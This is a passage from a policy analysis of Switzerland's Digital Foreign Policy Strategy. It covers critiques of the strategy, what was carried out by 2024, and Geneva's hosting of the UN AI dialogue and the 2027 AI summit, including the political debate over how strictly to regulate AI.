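Daniel Stauffacher, a former ambassador who heads the ICT4Peace Foundation, praised a "very comprehensive approach". He thought the size of a state mattered less in the network age, and that common rules were all the more important for Switzerland. He did not find the strategy too ambitious. In his view, the government had to set guidelines first, and could then form alliances and choose the subjects in which it had the necessary skills. Stauffacher had his own ties to this work. He had been closely involved in the 2003 summit in Geneva, and his foundation had observer status in the Geneva Dialogue.

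Nicolas Zahn of foraus, a Swiss foreign policy think tank, liked the attention to individuals and the idea of a Swiss data space. But he saw a gap between Switzerland's claims abroad and its politics at home. His example was net neutrality, the principle that network operators should treat all data traffic equally. He read the strategy as committing Switzerland to promote it internationally, while the Swiss parliament had long struggled with it. The strategy's main text is less definite. It only calls equal access to networks and network speed important. Zahn also doubted whether Switzerland was suited to be a global model for digitalisation.

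### The foraus paper of July 2022

Zahn returned to the subject with two co-authors in *Realitycheck der Ambitionen der Schweizer Digitalaussenpolitik* (Kohler, Pangrazzi and Zahn, 2022). The paper examined whether Switzerland could achieve its aims in digital foreign policy, and foraus presented it as the first comprehensive analysis of those aims. It cited Cassis's phrase "international capital" as one statement of the ambition.

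The critics welcomed the government's growing commitment and thanked Fanzun's former team for feedback. They found the government's aims coherent, but attributed this partly to how general the aims were. Foraus' press release, *Digitalaussenpolitik* (2022), was sharper in its conclusion that Switzerland lacked the coordination, capacity and political will to achieve its ambitions.

#### Resources and coordination

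Kohler and colleagues found that the government had hardly discussed its own resources in the strategy. It did not mention the reorganisation that produced the Digitalisation Division, which the FDFA announced only a few months later. They suspected this was partly because the document began as a reply to a postulate and became a strategy later.

They also worried about expertise. The FDFA still recruited diplomats as generalists, and its long reading list for the entrance competition included nothing on technology. As far as the three authors knew, diplomats new to digital policy had to teach themselves. They recommended internal training, a technology component in the competition, and secondments from research and industry.

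The government could answer part of this. In the strategy, it acknowledged that Switzerland must strengthen or build up the skills it needs for digital good offices, and it referred to its host-state plans of February 2019, which had their own budget, for infrastructure in Geneva. But it did not state in either passage how many people would work on digital foreign policy or with what funding.

Coordination was a related problem, because four of the seven departments had published major digital strategies with a foreign policy side. If a large company proposes a new internet protocol in a technical forum, for example, the communications office handles the forum while the FDFA is responsible for the geopolitics. The government had called for closer cooperation between departments but did not create a body for it. Two committees of federal councillors dealt with cyber risks and digitalisation,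 and the FDFA sat on neither. Kohler and colleagues suggested a new committee that would include the FDFA, or a group covering all departments, like the one in the government's China strategy.

#### The missing positions on the great powers

The paper's second complaint about the strategy's content was that it lacked specific positions and goals on the EU, the United States and China. Yet many of the practical questions concerned them. Huawei was helping to build a Swiss 5G network and ran a research site in Zurich. The United States had recruited 53 countries for an initiative against suppliers it did not trust. The EU was spending money to bring chip production to Europe, and Switzerland had to decide how far to join in.

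A reasonable defence of the omission is that Switzerland could hardly offer to mediate and, in the same document, list its disagreements with the parties. Kohler and colleagues accepted that the government wanted to keep room for negotiation, but asked that officials at least discuss their aims and the dangers regularly among themselves.

Other strategies in the cascade also fill some of the gap. The China strategy of 2021 calls for coordination with like-minded states, especially in the EU, and for a diverse market of suppliers so that Switzerland does not become dependent on one side. The Americas strategy of 2022 provides for a continuing digital dialogue with the United States. So the government did take positions, but they are spread across several documents and do not settle what Switzerland would do if two partners made incompatible demands.

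#### Political will and the multi-stakeholder model

The most serious criticism concerns Geneva itself. Kohler and colleagues saw three ways to give the city a lasting role in digital governance and found obstacles to each.

| Route | Obstacle |
|---|---|
| Widen the mandates of organisations already in Geneva | China and Russia have long wanted the ITU to take on the internet and technologies such as AI, but Western states are very sceptical |
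| Move existing organisations to Geneva | Most relevant UN bodies are already there, while ICANN and the main group for internet standards have their headquarters on the US west coast and no plans to leave |
| Create new organisations in Geneva | Other states offer to share the cost, and have won a World Health Organization centre for Berlin and a UNESCO centre for AI research for Ljubljana |

The UN technology envoy, one of the strategy's few specific ideas, was to be based in New York rather than Geneva. By the time of the paper, the UN panel that Switzerland had supported had not led to any permanent institutions.

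Two of Switzerland's aims conflict on the first route. The government wanted both a stronger Geneva and a multi-stakeholder approach, in which companies, researchers, technical experts and civil society help make the rules alongside governments. Governments make the decisions in the ITU, so giving it authority over the internet would make Geneva more important but reduce the other groups' influence. Switzerland did not back the Chinese and Russian efforts, for political reasons, and so passed up the most direct way of bringing decisions to the city.

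In the strategy, the Swiss Federal Council put both aims in the same paragraph and did not discuss any conflict between them. Its reasoning suggests that Switzerland can pursue both by strengthening the IGF secretariat, the Geneva Internet Platform and the Geneva Dialogue, which are all in Geneva and all bring in participants from outside government. But these are places for discussion, which Cassis had said in Berlin was not enough, and a city that hosts only discussions is a "leading centre for debate" but hardly a capital. The conflict is therefore real if Geneva is to be a capital, as in the interview, but much milder under the ambition the government adopted.

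Neutrality creates a similar tension. If Switzerland defends Western values loudly, others may doubt that Geneva is impartial, but staying quiet reduces its influence on the rules it depends on. Kohler and colleagues thought neutrality helped to explain why Switzerland was cautious about publicly blaming states for cyberattacks.

They saw the best opening in technologies that no institution had yet firmly claimed. GESDA already identified such subjects, but according to foraus its findings had no clear connection to the processes in which states make rules. Cassis had described that division of labour as deliberate, but someone else still has to make the connection. The three authors recommended the Montreux process on private military and security companies as a model. Switzerland had taken up that neglected subject early and invited those concerned to map out the problems. They wanted the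 government to do the same for at least one new digital field. In 2019, two of them had already proposed a scientific UN panel in Geneva to assess the development of AI.

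## What was carried out and what came after, 2021–2026

The FDFA set up a Digitalisation Division in 2021, the first year of the strategy, and gave it overall responsibility for putting the strategy into practice. The division had to represent Swiss interests in the digital space consistently and coordinate the other offices involved. In March 2024 the FDFA also listed these tasks:

- strengthening International Geneva as a hub for digital governance and making it more resilient to cyberattacks
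- contributing to innovative solutions for AI governance
- holding talks on digital and cyber matters with partner states
- serving as a centre of expertise for relations with companies, for example through the Geneva Dialogue
- leading an expert group to make sure that the various offices implemented the strategy
- building a network of "Digital Knots" among Swiss missions abroad.

The 2028 working group had asked for such a unit in 2019, along with staff with technical knowledge in the missions. The expert group also partly provided the coordination that foraus found missing, although the FDFA did not say it could settle disputes between departments.

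### Results by the end of 2024

When a follow-up strategy ends, the Swiss government reports on it in the next one, or in its annual foreign policy report if it plans no successor. The Federal Council's annual report for 2024, *Aussenpolitischer Bericht 2024*, published in February 2025, follows the 28 objectives of a newer foreign policy strategy rather than the 17 topics of the digital strategy, so some of the 2020 plans are hard to trace.

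The clearest result was the AI convention that the Council of Europe adopted in 2024. One of its committees had still been studying the idea in 2020. The convention is a limited treaty, compatible with moderate regulation. The Swiss government wrote that Switzerland had led the work on it, and singled it out when rating itself "on track" for digital governance as a whole.

Switzerland also wanted to give more researchers access to AI. At the World Economic Forum in January 2024, the FDFA, the federal institutes of technology in Zurich and Lausanne, and international partners launched the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN), which supports projects that serve the UN's sustainable development goals. ICAIN may be what became of the international AI centre mentioned in the 2020 strategy, though it is a network rather than a centre. The government did not report which projects ICAIN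 had helped or how much computing power they had received.

Progress on data spaces is harder to measure. The Federal Council reported that Switzerland had advanced several initiatives through the international network for digital self-determination, and that a national contact point for the Swiss "data ecosystem" began work on 1 January 2025. The Council did not name any cross-border data space already operating.

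The free flow of data, the other half of the 2020 data policy, did better. On 15 January 2024 the European Commission confirmed that Swiss law still protects personal data as well as EU law does, so data can keep moving freely between the two. The Commission relied on Switzerland's revised data protection act, which parliament had passed partly to stay compatible with the EU's rules, so domestic legislation probably did more for this aim than diplomacy.

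Applying existing law first also brought a success in cybersecurity. For the first time, states recognised within the UN that humanitarian law applies in cyberspace, but they still could not agree on what to do next.

Switzerland continued to support the Geneva Dialogue in 2024, but the government did not report whether the participating companies had drawn up the minimum security requirements they were planning in 2020. In its account of digital governance for 2024, the government did not mention the Swiss cloud or any results of the study it had commissioned.

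The Federal Council appointed a special representative for science diplomacy in 2021, but what the post achieved is equally unclear. The government did not mention the representative in its account of science diplomacy in 2024 and gave most of the credit to GESDA. The Open Quantum Institute, a platform at CERN to widen access to quantum technology, started that spring. In October, GESDA began a programme to help political decision-makers understand complex technologies.

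Switzerland, then a member of the UN Security Council, briefed the other members on the subject in August 2024. In October it held an event on scientific anticipation in New York, in which Cassis took part. These steps partly answer foraus's objection that GESDA lacked a link to rule-making. The Security Council can bind states, but the government reported no decision resulting from the event.

### Digital policy in the Foreign Policy Strategy 2024–27

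The Federal Council adopted its *Foreign Policy Strategy 2024–27* on 31 January 2024, eleven months before the digital strategy was due to end. Russia had invaded Ukraine two years earlier, and Europe was now the government's first priority. The new strategy has four thematic priorities: peace and security, prosperity and competitiveness, the environment, and democracy and governance. Digitalisation, a separate priority in 2020, is no longer one of them.

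The government set significantly fewer objectives than before to concentrate its efforts. Most digital policy now falls under two objectives in the chapter on democracy and governance. Objective 27 commits Switzerland to open and inclusive digital governance that respects human rights, to an international regulatory framework for AI, and to a global initiative for trustworthy data spaces. Objective 28 is to take a leading role in "anticipatory science diplomacy", the work GESDA does. The law on state behaviour online moved to the chapter on peace and security, and digital help for developing countries to the one on prosperity.

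Although the subject lost its separate priority, the government's language on AI became more definite:

| | Digital strategy, 2020 | Foreign Policy Strategy, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General aim | Moderate regulation that promotes AI and counteracts specific risks | An international regulatory framework for AI |
| Means | Support for the many projects already under way | The Council of Europe convention, technical standards, and new formats that include companies and researchers |
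| Autonomous weapons | Uphold humanitarian law while experts examine the need for regulation | Clear international regulations with broad support |
| Risks | Decisions that are opaque or discriminatory, or for which no human has final responsibility | Growing security risks in a divided world |

The passage on new technologies does not use the phrase "moderate regulation", but Switzerland kept the same method in cybersecurity, where it still wanted to clarify how international law applies and then look for gaps. On AI and autonomous weapons, it had gone further and now asked for new rules. Its call for rules on weapons came four months before the FDFA set out the two-tier proposal to the UN.

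The Swiss Federal Council also gave more weight to private standards bodies such as ISO and the IEC, both in Geneva. Switzerland wanted closer contact with them because they would be mainly responsible for putting the AI convention into technical practice. This follows from the government's 2020 warning about technical standards that defeat legal requirements. Relying on these bodies also means that the treaty's practical effect depends considerably on organisations that governments do not control.

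The government's approach to confidential data shifted from infrastructure to law. In 2020 it was studying a Swiss cloud, but in 2024 it wanted the data of governments and international organisations to have immunity even in clouds in other countries. It was also examining whether an international clearing house could decide who may access data when states and cloud providers disagree. Such a body could help when prosecutors need data stored abroad, but it would need the consent of the states concerned. The government did not mention the idea again in its account of digital governance for 2024.

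Cassis again signed the foreword and again gave AI one sentence. He expected new forms of AI to shape society much as the internet and smartphones had. In 2020 he had stressed the possibilities of AI, but now he listed it among several epoch-defining changes, alongside new centres of power and the climate crisis. He did not say how states should regulate it. He wrote that geopolitics was "pushing back the application of rules at a global level", which is a problem for a policy that starts from existing international law.

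### No second digital strategy

The Digital Foreign Policy Strategy expired at the end of 2024, and no separate strategy has replaced it. The Swiss Federal Council said in its report for 2024 that further work would rest on the Foreign Policy Strategy 2024–27, the arms control and disarmament strategy, the domestic "Digital Switzerland" strategy and the National Cyberstrategy. In June 2026, the FDFA's list of current follow-up strategies, *Thematic strategies*, included strategies for consular services, international cooperation and communication abroad, but none for digital policy.

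The four documents are monitored and reported on separately, so it has become harder to see whether Switzerland is achieving its digital aims as a whole. Foraus had already complained in 2022 that responsibility was spread across too many strategies and departments. The arms control strategy was also a weak basis, because it ran only until 2025 and a mid-term review had found its aims still valid but impossible to carry out in the current context. That finding covered nuclear and chemical weapons as well as cyberspace and autonomous weapons.

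In 2025 the Digitalisation Division lost its independence too. The FDFA replaced it with a Digital and New Tech Policy Section inside the Prosperity and Sustainability Division, a name it intended for a transitional phase. According to the FDFA, putting digital expertise into a broader structure would make better use of synergies and reflect how digitalisation affects every field of international cooperation. This has some merit, since trade, development and security all have a digital side. But a section ranks below a division, and the FDFA had created the division because the subject needed one office to coordinate it.

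The section took over most of the work. It promotes Geneva as a digital hub, helps to create data spaces, and takes part in drafting international rules for AI that should leave room for innovation while maintaining ethical standards. It also handles the international measures of the National Cyberstrategy. The FDFA's September 2025 list of the section's tasks does not include the expert group or the Digital Knots.

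### Geneva in July 2026

The ambition for Geneva continued after the strategy ended. On 6 and 7 July 2026 the city hosted the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The EU's diplomatic service counted more than 4,200 participants and representatives from over 170 countries (EEAS, *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, 2026). The ITU's AI for Good summit and the forum of the World Summit on the Information Society took place in the same week. The government had argued in 2020 that the expertise already in Geneva would attract more, and this seems to have been right at least for meetings.

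Albert Rösti, head of the Federal Department of the Environment, Transport, Energy and Communications (DETEC), spoke for Switzerland and addressed the dialogue on behalf of about 40 countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, which Switzerland chaired that year. According to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), he wanted AI governance to put people at the centre and rest firmly on human rights. He also called for real participation by groups outside government, and warned of arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions. These positions all agree with the 2020 strategy, including its multi-stakeholder approach.

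Rösti told the press that he was fairly proud of having secured the first dialogue, because Geneva had been competing with New York. The next will take place in the United States in May 2027, according to Corriere del Ticino's *IA* (2026). Geneva had secured an event, not one of the "institutional pillars" that the government had hoped for in 2020.

### The summit of June 2027

Geneva will also host the next global AI summit, part of a series that began at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom in 2023. Rösti proposed a Swiss summit during the Paris meeting in February 2025 and thought it could take place as early as 2026. Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister proposes AI summit in Switzerland* quotes him as saying it would be a good way to position the country "with its universities and companies".

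The Federal Council backed the idea of hosting a global AI summit on 25 June 2025, but for 2027. It hoped to help shape the debate on international governance, strengthen Switzerland as a research location, and draw attention to international law and fundamental rights, according to its *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025). The last of these aims is the closest to the digital strategy. President Guy Parmelin announced Geneva as the venue at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. He called the city "the epicentre of multilateralism", according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host the summit in 2028.

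Cassis's department, the FDFA, gradually took a smaller part in the summit. In June 2025 the government expected DETEC and the FDFA to organise it jointly. By January 2026 DETEC was preparing it "with the support of" the FDFA, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). In August the government put DETEC in charge, with the FDFA, the economics department and other offices cooperating. This helps explain why Rösti rather than Cassis became the project's main public voice, even though it fits the 2020 plan for Geneva so well.

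The August decision also set the summit's programme and leadership. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and names two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity and progress for all, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The government wants partnerships and joint approaches that last beyond the summit, but has not said what they should contain. It appointed Fabiola Gianotti, director-general of CERN from 2016 to 2025, as its delegate. She has overall responsibility for coordination and is to bring in senior participants from Switzerland and abroad.

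The organisers expect the main event on 21 and 22 June 2027 to cost nearly CHF 6 million, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). That is twice what the FDFA gave GESDA for its first three years, but modest for a global summit. In 2025 the government assumed that the existing budget, third parties and sponsors would cover the summit without additional costs. It has since said that sponsors will have no influence on the agenda or the political results.

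### "Minimal" governance and the demand for results

On 8 July 2026, after the UN dialogue, Rösti said he favoured international AI governance as long as it was "minimal", in the words of Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). Corriere del Ticino reported that he thought the UN should propose the basic rules and companies should have a certification system for good practice. He did not want the summit's final message to focus on the threats from AI.

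"Minimal" regulation differs slightly from the moderate regulation of 2020. Under the 2020 procedure, the number of new rules depends on how many gaps states find, whereas "minimal" sets the preferred amount in advance. The two lead to the same result only if states find few gaps. The Federal Council did not use the word "minimal" in its August announcement, where it treated safe use and prosperity as equally important.

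Rösti acknowledged that Switzerland has little influence compared with the United States and China, which together have about 90 per cent of the world's AI capacity according to Corriere del Ticino, but he thought a neutral intermediary could still give useful advice. He planned to invite the heads of state and government of earlier host countries and of Switzerland's neighbours, and hoped that other countries would send the ministers responsible for AI.

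At a forum in Bern in September, he said the summit's most important aim was to show that Switzerland offers the best conditions for investing in AI projects, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). He said business and research would provide most of the innovation in the summit's theme, while the state would be responsible for trust. He acknowledged that no country could answer the open questions about AI regulation alone. The 2020 strategy also had economic aims, but it presented Geneva mainly as a place where states could work out common rules.

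Politicians from several parties opposed this approach. In the column *IA*, Hurni (2026), a Social Democratic member of the Council of States, warned of the dangers of too little regulation and argued that Switzerland had a decisive part to play. In early October, Schurter (2026) reported in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* that National Councillors from all parliamentary groups wanted the summit to focus on global AI risks.

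Gerhard Andrey (2026), a Green National Councillor from Fribourg, wrote in *Parldigi direkt* that AI systems were becoming more powerful within weeks and months, and that this summit, not a later one, had to make the difference. He asked for an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, like those that already exist for nuclear energy, major banks and dangerous chemical or biological substances. He also wanted standards and independent testing, since developers still largely test their own models.

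His proposals would give Switzerland permanent tasks:

- The National Test Institute for Cybersecurity could become an independent testing body for AI whose findings count internationally.
- Geneva could become the place where states negotiate rules for the most critical AI systems, as Basel has been for banks for over fifty years.
- Switzerland could contribute its open-source language model Apertus and its supercomputer Alps to a decentralised "CERN" for AI.

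The last of these revives the idea that the 2028 working group passed on in 2019. Andrey's proposal for Geneva goes further than the government did in 2020, because he wants states to agree on rules there, not only debate them. He did not say who would pay for the new bodies or why the United States and China would accept their authority.

Members of all parliamentary groups have submitted a motion calling for this level of ambition and the necessary funds. According to Andrey, the Federal Council hesitated at first but now recommends accepting the motion and has begun to speak more ambitiously about the summit. If parliament accepts the motion, the government will have to reconcile it with Rösti's wish that the summit's final message not focus on the threats.
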